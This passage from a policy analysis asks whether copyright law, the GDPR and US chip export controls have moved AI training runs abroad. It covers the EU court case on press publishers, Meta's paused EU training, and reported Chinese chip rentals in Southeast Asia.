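The Court may well leave that point undecided. On 3 November 2026 its Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, recommended that it reject both training questions. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions hypothetical because training is not an "online use" of Like Company's articles and no evidence shows that Google trained Gemini on them.

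Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses training even though the questions about it are hypothetical, including whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, but warns that some of these views are provisional. Szpunar considers that training involves copying, and that the mining exception generally permits it. Opponents of the exception had hoped that the "three-step test" would keep AI training outside it. Under this treaty rule, exceptions must cover special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar rejects the argument based on this test.

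Szpunar attaches two conditions, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers may not bypass technical barriers or collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. An owner can opt out with robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors may collect. A sentence in the site's terms of use might also be enough, if current web-crawling programs can reliably understand it.

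Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. The Court often follows its Advocates General, and if it did so here, developers would have less to gain by leaving the EU. A developer in Finland would know that it could lawfully train on most of the public web, which is more certainty than American trial courts have so far given any developer. It would still have to exclude pages whose owners had opted out, as many news publishers already have.

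Where the model was trained matters little for claims over the chatbot's answers. Szpunar considers that the publishers' right can apply to those answers consistently with the territorial limits of copyright law. Gemini retrieves articles from the web when a user asks a question, and Google could infringe the right by bypassing a paywall or by reusing an article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original.

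Courts may also have to decide how close a connection with Europe a foreign service needs before European copyright law applies to it. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* discusses this question in connection with a dispute over the diarist's manuscripts. It recalls Szpunar's suggestion in an earlier case that a country's copyright law might apply to an online broadcast simply because people there can watch it. The Court never decided that case. If courts applied his idea to AI, copyright owners could bring claims against a service that had never sought European customers. Those claims would still concern what the service shows to people in Europe, and would not make the earlier copying in Japan unlawful.

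### The EU's condition for selling a model

EU lawmakers foresaw that a developer might train abroad to avoid opt-outs. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of their training content. Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory text, adds that the policy duty should apply wherever the training took place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* describes the recital's reason as a "level playing field", meaning that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU market through laxer copyright standards elsewhere.

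Suppose Larkfield trained in Japan on photographs whose European owners had opted out. Japanese law would allow the copying, but if providers must do what the recital describes, Larkfield would not meet a condition for offering the model to its German customers.

Quintais (2025) sets out the main objection in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. Training is subject to the copyright law of the place where it occurs, while the AI Act regulates any model available to users in the EU and, in a recital, tries to extend its reach to training elsewhere. In MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), Quintais says the recital brings more confusion than clarity, since training abroad remains subject to local copyright rules even if the developer later releases the model in Europe. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) adds that this reach abroad appears only in the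 recital and not in Article 53, which has more legal force.

Poesen reports that a growing number of scholars reply by treating compliance with EU copyright law as a "market entry requirement". They hold that the law and its opt-outs apply to a model trained abroad once a provider places it on the EU market. This reply is easier to defend if the EU is only deciding which models companies may offer to Europeans, much as it decides which toys they may sell. Larkfield's copying in Japan would then remain lawful, and the photographers would have no claim for damages.

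Put that way, the reply is persuasive about the form of the rule but understates its effect. A manufacturer can modify a toy before exporting it, but Larkfield cannot remove the photographs' influence from the weights without expensive retraining, so it would have to follow EU opt-outs while collecting data in Japan. Even so, trade law already includes conditions on how goods are produced. The EU, for example, requires imported meat to come from animals slaughtered abroad under welfare standards equivalent to its own.

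So the EU could probably adopt such a condition if it wrote one clearly. It is less certain that the AI Act already contains one, because Article 53 requires only that developers have a copyright policy. If any policy is enough, Larkfield could write one that covers its conduct in the EU and keep using the loophole. If the policy has to cover training abroad, as the recital suggests, training in Japan would give no copyright advantage to any company that wants European customers, which nearly all leading developers outside China do.

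Other legislatures have considered similar rules. Rättzén notes that Brazil has signalled that it intends to follow the EU. In January 2025 the British House of Lords voted to make developers with links to the UK comply with British copyright law wherever the copying took place, but the House of Commons later removed the provision.

Practical considerations may matter as much as the wording of the law. A developer normally collects data for a model once and sells that model worldwide. A separate European version without the opted-out works would require another training run, so it's cheaper to leave those works out from the start. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to observe a common robots.txt signal against AI training. A company that respects such a signal everywhere gives up much of the advantage of training under the more permissive laws of Japan or Singapore.

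### Patents and start-ups are not training runs

On the other side, Douzenis cites a finding that countries with lenient copyright rules had 38% more AI patents than stricter countries, and 32% more AI ventures each month. Douzenis attributes these figures to research cited in an Oxford Economics study, but does not name that research, describe its design, or say who paid for the study.

If the researchers compared permissive countries with restrictive ones, the difference could reflect universities, investors or the size of the software industry. A strong AI industry could also lead to a lenient law, because more companies would be asking for one. Comparing countries before and after they changed their laws would give much better evidence. Until it is clear which comparison the researchers made, the 38% should not be read as the effect of copyright law.

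Even a sound estimate would be weak evidence of where frontier models are trained. A company can file a patent in one country for work it did in another, and many AI patents cover cameras, medical devices or factory equipment that need no frontier model. A new venture may be five people building a product on a model that OpenAI trained in Texas. Copyright law could easily affect thousands of small firms that have neither lawyers nor money for licences without affecting the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

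Douzenis writes that Japan's experience shows that favourable copyright rules cannot make up for every weakness in other areas. Singapore and Malaysia, two of the seven countries compared, also fit the relocation argument poorly. Singapore has the most flexible rules of the seven, while Malaysia's are more uncertain or restrictive. Yet Epoch AI tracks large data centres in Johor, Malaysia, across the strait from Singapore. Singapore is short of land and power, and paused new data centres from 2019 to early 2022. Developers don't necessarily train frontier models at the Johor sites, so this is only indirect evidence about training, but it suggests that builders in the region cared more about land and electricity than about copyright.

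Companies with a stake in the outcome pay for some of the research in this field. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, discloses financial support from Meta, a defendant in copyright cases over training. Biga calls the EU's opt-out balanced but argues that it gives up some of the economic gains an unrestricted exception could bring. A reader would want to see the same result from someone without a stake, though Meta's funding doesn't make the analysis wrong.

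Biga also argues that restrictive countries lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. Territoriality weakens this argument for material already online, because an American developer can copy Polish web pages in the United States. The argument works better for books and documents that exist only on paper in a local archive, because someone has to scan them there, under local law.

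### What developers did

Leading American developers had good reason to consider training abroad. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Rättzén listed more than fifteen American suits over training by the autumn of 2024. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Japan's exception had been in force for years, while no American court had ruled on whether training a generative model was fair use.

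Developers kept building data centres in the United States. In 2024, xAI opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, and construction began on the Abilene site in Texas that OpenAI now uses. OpenAI also opened an office in Tokyo that year, but there is no sign that it moved frontier training there.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors and publishers over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. At the legal maximum, damages for that many works would have been about $72 billion. A company facing that risk might rationally accept considerable expense and delay to avoid it.

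The settlement probably cost Anthropic less than a slow move would have. If the Carnegie researchers' estimate for a 100-megawatt site grows in proportion to size, a gigawatt campus loses nearly $1.8 billion by opening three months late. Moving the training would also have done little to help Anthropic, because the judge had already found the training lawful and the remaining dispute was about how the company had obtained and kept the books. Anthropic could have avoided that dispute by getting the books lawfully, without a new data centre. In 2026 it agreed to rent more computing power in Tennessee.

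These decisions do not rule out copyright law moving a training run abroad. The developers may have stayed because they expected to win on fair use, and in June 2025 two judges largely agreed with them. A US Supreme Court ruling that training on copyrighted works generally needs permission would be a better test. Even then, developers could buy licences, as several already do from news publishers, or lobby Congress to change the law. Buying licences would probably be quicker than moving abroad, because few foreign clusters are large enough for a frontier run.

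Japan has also become legally riskier for developers than its statute suggests. In August 2025 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* sued the American company Perplexity in Tokyo, and *Nikkei* and *Asahi Shimbun* soon did the same. Each publisher asked for around ¥2.2 billion (roughly $15 million). Perplexity runs a search service that uses articles to answer questions, so the suits resemble Like Company's complaint about Gemini more than a complaint about training. A developer that moved its training to Japan could still face claims there over the service it sells, though the suits do not show that Article 30-4 fails to protect the training itself.

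Stability AI probably did not choose where to train for copyright reasons, though it is the closest to a documented case because training outside Britain helped it in court. The documentation for the first version of Stable Diffusion lists Amazon's cloud in the eastern United States as the place of training. Copyright law there was unsettled and damages were high, so a company looking for permissive law would have been unlikely to choose it, and Getty has sued Stability AI there too. Amazon's ready supply of chips is a simpler explanation for the choice.

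The same model shows how a developer can benefit from a lenient copyright rule without moving its training. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, a list of links to billions of captioned pictures, with some funding from Stability AI. LAION downloaded the pictures to check that the captions matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued, and in 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the exception for scientific research covered the download. An appeal court upheld that result in December 2025. Copyright owners cannot opt out of the research exception, and a company collecting the pictures for its own commercial model could not have relied on it.

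## Do privacy laws change where data is held and models are trained?

Developers can rarely avoid privacy law by copying data abroad, as they can with some copyright rules, because the strictest privacy laws apply to companies and the people they serve, wherever the servers are. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, has led developers to leave out European data and delay products in Europe. No public record shows a developer moving a frontier training run because of the GDPR.

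### Whom the GDPR covers

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which includes collecting it, storing it and training models on it. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, such as an email address or a post on a named account. A company needs one of six legal grounds for processing. Consent is the best known, but AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interest". This ground lets a company use data without asking permission, provided that it has a lawful aim, needs the data for that aim, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Those people can still object.

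The law covers a company with an establishment in the EU, such as a subsidiary, when it processes data in connection with that establishment's activities, even if the servers are elsewhere. It also covers a company with no European office if it processes the data of people in the EU in offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a grid showing which firms the GDPR covers, based on where the firm is and whose data it uses. The law covers an American firm if it uses any data on people in the EU, and a European firm even if all its data concern Americans. So a start-up in Paris that trains on posts by Texans has to comply, while a rival in Texas that trains on the same posts does not. This gives founders some reason to set up the company outside the EU, but the Paris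 start-up would still have to comply if it used a data centre elsewhere.

Separate rules restrict sending personal data out of the EU. Transfers are simplest to countries whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. These include Japan, Britain and, for companies that join a special framework, the United States. For other countries, companies usually sign standard contracts and have to check that local law does not undermine those contracts. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring European users' data to the United States without enough protection. This was the largest of the 1,730 GDPR fines on which Demirer and colleagues collected data.

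### A developer in Texas

Suppose Copperline, an invented social network based in Austin, trains its models in Texas on its users' public posts, including posts by people in Germany. An Irish subsidiary runs the network in Europe, so the GDPR applies. Copperline must have a legal ground for the training, tell users about the training, and let them object. The subsidiary also needs a lawful way to send the posts to Texas.

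Copperline gains nothing by renting chips in Malaysia instead. The GDPR still applies for the same reason, and transferring the data becomes harder because the European Commission has not found Malaysia's data protection adequate.

Copperline could close its Irish subsidiary and serve Europeans from Austin. The law would still apply, but now because Copperline offers a service to people in the EU. German users would be sending their posts directly to Texas, which EU regulators' guidance does not count as a transfer, so the duties on transfers would not apply to that step. But a company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the regulator of the country where that office is. Without one, Copperline could face separate action from every national regulator in the EU.

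Copperline could also leave the European market and scrape Germans' public posts from other websites. The law would then cover it only if the scraping related to monitoring people's behaviour, and it's unclear whether scraping to train a language model does. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search engine from scraped photographs, denied that European law covered it. Several EU regulators fined it anyway, and in October 2025 a British tribunal held that Britain's version of the GDPR applied. But Clearview's customers look up individuals, which is closer to monitoring than training a model on millions of posts is.

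Enforcement is also weaker against a company with no European office or assets. When Italy's regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but had little ability to inspect servers in China.

Copperline's surest way to avoid the legal problem is to remove the Germans' posts from the dataset. It would lose some data but could keep its chips in Texas.

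Developers have not moved their chips to avoid privacy fines because moving them would not have removed the risk. The possible fines are otherwise large enough to justify a move. A GDPR fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €20 million if that is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so its maximum fine is about $6.6 billion, which is more than the estimated $5 billion cost of opening a gigawatt campus a year late.

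### How ordinary firms responded

Demirer and colleagues provide the best quantitative evidence of what firms did when the GDPR took effect. They used 2015 to 2021 records from one of the largest cloud providers, which showed how much data each customer stored and how much processor time it used each month, and in which data centres. The storage analysis compares 16,281 European firms with 16,409 American ones, and the computation analysis covers about 19,000 firms. The researchers adjusted for industry and earlier cloud use, so they compared a German retailer, for example, with American retailers that had used the cloud about as much.

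European and American firms had followed similar paths before May 2018. In the first year after that, European firms' storage fell by 12.9% relative to American firms', and by the second year the gap was 25.7%. The gap for computation was 7.8% in the first year and 15.4% in the second. These figures come from the February 2026 revision of a working paper. They are differences in logarithms, which the researchers read as percentages. Exact conversion gives second-year falls of about 23% for storage and 14% for computation. European firms' storage may have kept growing, only more slowly than American firms', so the relative fall does not necessarily mean that they deleted data.

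The pattern does not seem to come from firms switching to another cloud provider or to their own servers. Demirer and colleagues found similar results among firms that used only this provider, and among start-ups, which seldom own servers. Price differences are also an unlikely explanation, because prices did not diverge between the two regions.

The study found a fall in use, but it was not designed to detect whether firms moved data abroad. It leaves out firms that already used data centres on both continents, which could most easily have shifted data between them. A side test comes closer to measuring relocation. It found that after the GDPR, European firms were no more likely than American ones to start using data centres on both continents. If many European firms had been sending data to America to escape the law, the share starting to use both should have risen.

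The study's main results stop in March 2020, well before ChatGPT, and the processor time that retailers and manufacturers use is a poor guide to a frontier training run. Its cost estimates may apply more widely. The study estimates that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22.4% on average but total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6%, partly because firms spend much more on computation than on data. Larger and more computation-heavy firms had smaller increases. Frontier developers are extremely large and computation-heavy, so everyday compliance costs probably matter little to them, although an order to stop using the data could matter much more.

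### Meta's year without European posts

According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the Irish regulator in March 2024 that it planned to train its language models on public posts by adults in the EU. Ireland takes the lead because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* adds that the regulator had at first wanted to approve the project but saw a need for more discussion after protests.

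The pause affected products too. Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (2024) reported that Meta was putting its European AI expansion on hold. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) noted that neither the training nor the launch had a new date. In July, Meta said it would also withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because of Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licence for the image models in Llama 3.2, released that September, excluded people and companies based in the EU, but Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models.

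Meta continued to train and release models during the pause. It published Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time, in July 2024, a month after the pause began. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, still without any training on European users' posts under the paused plan. Meta launched a text-only version of its assistant in the EU in March 2025 and said it had not trained the underlying model on its EU users' data.

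In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the board of European privacy regulators issued an opinion on AI models, with general criteria for judging whether a developer may rely on legitimate interest. Meta then revised its plan, which had never included private posts. According to the Data Protection Commission, Meta gave users longer notice and an easier objection form, and added filters to the training data and the models' output.

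On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to stop Meta's training before it began. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling in Consumer Advice Center NRW e.V*, the court found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, needed large amounts of data, and had done enough to protect users that its interests outweighed theirs. Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA* reports that Meta started training on the posts four days later. That was about a year later than it had first planned (Freshfields, 2025).

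The judges were least sure about sensitive data, such as information on health or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that they saw no obstacle where users had publicly posted such details about themselves. For details about somebody else, they thought the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data would take effect only once that person asked for removal, though they had doubts. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* points out that the ruling came in urgent proceedings and does not bind other courts. A later court could still decide that Meta should have left the posts out of its training data.

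### Britain, Brazil and X

Regulators elsewhere challenged the same kind of training in the summer of 2024. Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the social network X to court over the use of its posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok.

| Case | Use of posts stopped | What happened next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, EU | June 2024 | Meta began training on posts in May 2025 | Assistant arrived in March 2025; licence excluded EU users from some models |
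| Meta, UK | June 2024 | Meta announced a restart in September 2024 | Assistant arrived in October 2024 |
| Meta, Brazil | July 2024 | Regulator lifted its order in August 2024, with conditions | Meta suspended AI tools in July; assistant arrived in October |
| X, EU | August 2024 | X permanently gave up posts gathered from May to August 2024 | Grok stayed available |

None of these disputes is known to have moved a training run, and xAI kept building in Memphis.

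Britain and the EU make a useful comparison because Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged after leaving the Union. The ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) confirms that the British regulator had also asked for a pause. Yet Meta resumed its plans in Britain eight months earlier than in the EU, and said it would release its multimodal models in Britain. Since the law was nearly the same, Meta must have been responding to something else. Meta said it faced less regulatory uncertainty in Britain. That is plausible, but Meta was also campaigning for looser EU rules at the time, and withholding a model from the EU made its complaint more persuasive.

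In Brazil, the fine for disobeying the order was 50,000 reais a day, or about $3 million a year. Meta could have treated that as a minor expense, but it obeyed, perhaps because it did not want a lasting conflict with the regulator of a country with about 100 million Facebook users. The authority lifted the order after Meta promised to notify users, make objecting easier and temporarily exclude the data of under-18s.

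The Grok case shows that a developer can stop training on disputed data from a region and still offer its product there. X had turned on a setting that let it train on users' posts unless they opted out. Days after the regulator went to the Irish High Court, X agreed to stop using the disputed posts from European users, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. European subscribers could use Grok throughout. In April 2025, the regulator opened a wider inquiry into X's use of European posts for training.

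Privacy regulators had already delayed products before 2024. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the Italian regulator, and Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU nearly four months later than in Britain. Apple, by contrast, blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms when it held back several AI features there in 2024.

### Japan and the EU are loosening their rules

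Japan passed amendments to its privacy law on 10 July 2026 and promulgated them a week later. Companies there can already collect and use most personal information without consent if they state the purpose, but they generally need consent to pass it to another company. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) describes a new exception that lets companies share data without consent to produce statistics or analysis, which includes AI training. The exception applies only if the risk to individuals is low, the companies publish what they are doing, and the recipient does not pass the data on.

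Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, stresses that the bill also tightened enforcement. The regulator will be able to impose financial penalties itself for the first time, based on what a company earned from the violation. These penalties will usually be far less than the 4% of worldwide revenue that the EU's GDPR allows.

The government has until July 2028 to bring the exception into force, and the regulator still has to specify which activities qualify. An official record lists the Personal Information Protection Commission's *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026), a draft overview from late August of the orders and rules still to come.

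The change gives developers little reason to train in Japan. As PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains, the law also covers foreign companies that handle data on people in Japan in order to serve them. Japanese law separately requires consent for many transfers of personal data abroad. If the new rules leave that requirement in place for AI training data, a developer might keep and clean Japanese data in Japan, but it would not need a frontier cluster there to do so.

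The EU is still considering a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes how the package would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI. Pseudonymised data, which has been stripped of names, would also no longer count as personal for a company that cannot identify the people in it.

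Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states' draft rejected the article on AI training. But their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), again names legitimate interest as a ground for developing and operating AI. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data, though a new article on pseudonymised data brings back part of the Commission's idea.

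Sensitive data would still face tighter limits. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), such data could appear in a training set only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete them. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The privacy group noyb, which had filed complaints against Meta's plan in 2024, calls the text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In its response of 23 October 2026, noyb argues that AI companies' interests would now generally outweigh users' rights, and that the promised safeguards repeat existing duties. KIberblick reads the text more mildly, because legitimate interest always involves weighing the company's interests against those of the people concerned. That reading of the wording seems right, though a judge might well give AI companies'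 interests more weight once lawmakers had named their activity in the law. noyb makes a stronger case that the largest platforms would gain most, since they hold the most data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) similarly finds that the existing law favours companies that deal directly with consumers.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and must then negotiate with the member states. If the article is adopted, it will mostly confirm what Meta has been doing since May 2025. Developers would have less reason to hold products back from Europe but no new reason to build there, because a developer such as Copperline could rely on the same article while training in Texas.

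### What gives way first

Developers have responded to privacy law mainly by changing which data they use, and less often by delaying or withholding products, probably because both cost less than moving a frontier training run. A developer can filter out a country's posts with software and add them to a later model if the regulator agrees. Holding back a product loses some revenue in one market for a few months. Moving a training run requires finding another cluster, and the same privacy law would usually still apply.

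Privacy law sometimes changes where companies store data, but it can draw the data towards the stricter jurisdiction. TikTok began keeping European users' data in data centres in Ireland and Norway after years of criticism over access from China. In May 2025 the Irish regulator still fined it €530 million, largely because staff in China had been able to view the data. In February 2025 OpenAI began offering some business customers storage in Europe, which it presented as a way to meet local requirements. Both companies could store data in Europe without training their models there.

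## Have export controls moved Chinese training runs abroad?

US export controls have very probably moved some Chinese training runs to Southeast Asia. Copyright and privacy law are not known to have had a similar effect. Chinese developers could not buy the best American chips for use at home, but until November 2026 they could usually rent them legally abroad. The number and size of the runs they moved are not public.

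### What the controls covered before November 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the controls, explaining that China could use AI models trained on such chips to improve its weapons and surveillance.

The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These chips calculated about as fast as its A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so they were legal to sell. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, cites estimates that Chinese customers obtained about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted both in late 2023.

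Since then BIS has judged chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main threshold in the 2023 rule is 4,800, with lower limits for some chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power.

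The 2023 rule also introduced a headquarters test. Suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, even if the chips were going to a third country. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

In April 2025, the Trump administration also restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, according to CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*. ChinaTalk cites estimates that Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by then. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later noted that the US government had approved H20 exports only in limited quantities.

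The United States then loosened one part of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, lets officials consider some sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. These limits allow Nvidia's H200 but not its newer Blackwell chips. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.

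The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Johor.

Some exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration had moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the test had applied since November 2023 and still did. Genuine data centre operators that were otherwise following the rules could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

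By June 2026, a company with Chinese headquarters faced the following rules:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Buying it for use in China | Buying it for use in Malaysia | Renting it in Malaysia from a non-Chinese operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Generally no licence |
| H200 | 16,000 | Licence considered case by case | Refusal presumed | Generally no licence |
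| B200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed | Generally no licence |

### Why renting was outside the controls

Renting chips generally needed no licence because the controls regulated who received the chips. Suppose Yunqiao, an invented developer in Hangzhou, wants to train on B200s. Its suppliers would need a licence to send them to Hangzhou or to Yunqiao's own site in Johor, and BIS would presumably refuse it in either case. But a Japanese company could install B200s in its Johor data centre and rent time on them to Yunqiao. Yunqiao would send data and instructions and get back the trained weights without receiving a chip.

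Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security could have restricted Chinese companies' rental of chips in data centres outside the United States by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but had not used that power. It had less authority over data centres in the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent the same chips in Texas.

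Tan suggests that the inaction may have been partly deliberate. Rentals earned American companies money and may have given US intelligence agencies a view of Chinese AI work. Washington could also keep the threat of ending them for later, while acting too early could have led China, which dominates the supply of rare earths, to retaliate. This explanation is plausible, but opposition from industry and foreign governments would also explain much of the delay. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS control remote access as an export. The bill was still in the Senate in August, and in November BIS issued its own rule.

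Some rentals were unlawful even before that rule. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, explains that companies on US sanctions or export blacklists could break the law by renting controlled chips without a licence. A customer could also break the law by lying to an operator about who controlled the customer's company.

US officials now question whether some past arrangements were lawful. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of training on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get round the controls. Moonshot had recently released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in several tests. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China opposed turning technology and trade into political issues.

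BIS enforcement staff then began reviewing how Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these companies as renting the chips legally. Whether Moonshot rented its chips legally depends on facts that are not public, such as who received the chips in Thailand and what the operator knew about its customer.

### What has been reported about training abroad

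The most direct account is *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a November 2025 *Financial Times* report reprinted in *The Irish Times*. Two people with direct knowledge told the *Financial Times* that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The two said offshore training had increased steadily since the April 2025 limit on Nvidia's H20 chip. The companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. A data centre operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" because the best models need the best chips. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance responded to requests for comment.

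The word of two unnamed people is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry, and the operator earns money from this business. But several people who work in data centres told *Caijing* much the same, describing a practice of training models abroad and serving users at home. Training needs the most powerful chips, while Chinese chips can handle much of the work of answering users.

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), in *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a smaller project in more detail. It reports that in March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train a model and take it back to China. Malaysia's government said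 it was checking the story, according to *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune.

DeepSeek is the reported exception. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that it was training its models in China. DeepSeek had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect and was working closely with Huawei, which had engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou. Neither company commented.

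Other reports give the size of a lease but less detail about its purpose. Tan cites press reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train financial and scientific AI, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Tencent has also leased 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia.

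The table below compares these leases with the frontier-sized run in the earlier Larkfield example, which would use 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. It counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk does, and assumes that each Malaysian server held eight H100-class chips and that the Oracle lease is for Blackwells.

| Customer | Reported chips | H100-equivalents | Time to finish a frontier-sized run |
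|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' employer, Malaysia | About 300 servers | 2,400 | About 10 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 | More than 4 years |
| Tencent, Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | 8 months |
| Tencent, Oracle in Southeast Asia | 100,000 chips | 250,000 | 5 weeks |

The two best-described cases are therefore far too small for frontier training. Tan similarly says that INF Tech had enough chips to adapt a frontier model but not to train a new one. The Oracle lease would be large enough if most of the chips were at one site, but Tencent could equally use them to serve customers. Evidence that Chinese companies trained leading models abroad comes mainly from the *Financial Times*' sources and from Kratsios. As a senior official, Kratsios may have seen intelligence that journalists have not, but he was also making a public case against a Chinese competitor.

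### How much foreign capacity Chinese companies use

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of the data centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. This base case uses known owners and tenants, while the upper bound of 63% assumes that every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Nearly a third of the capacity therefore has tenants that Garcia Herrero could not identify.

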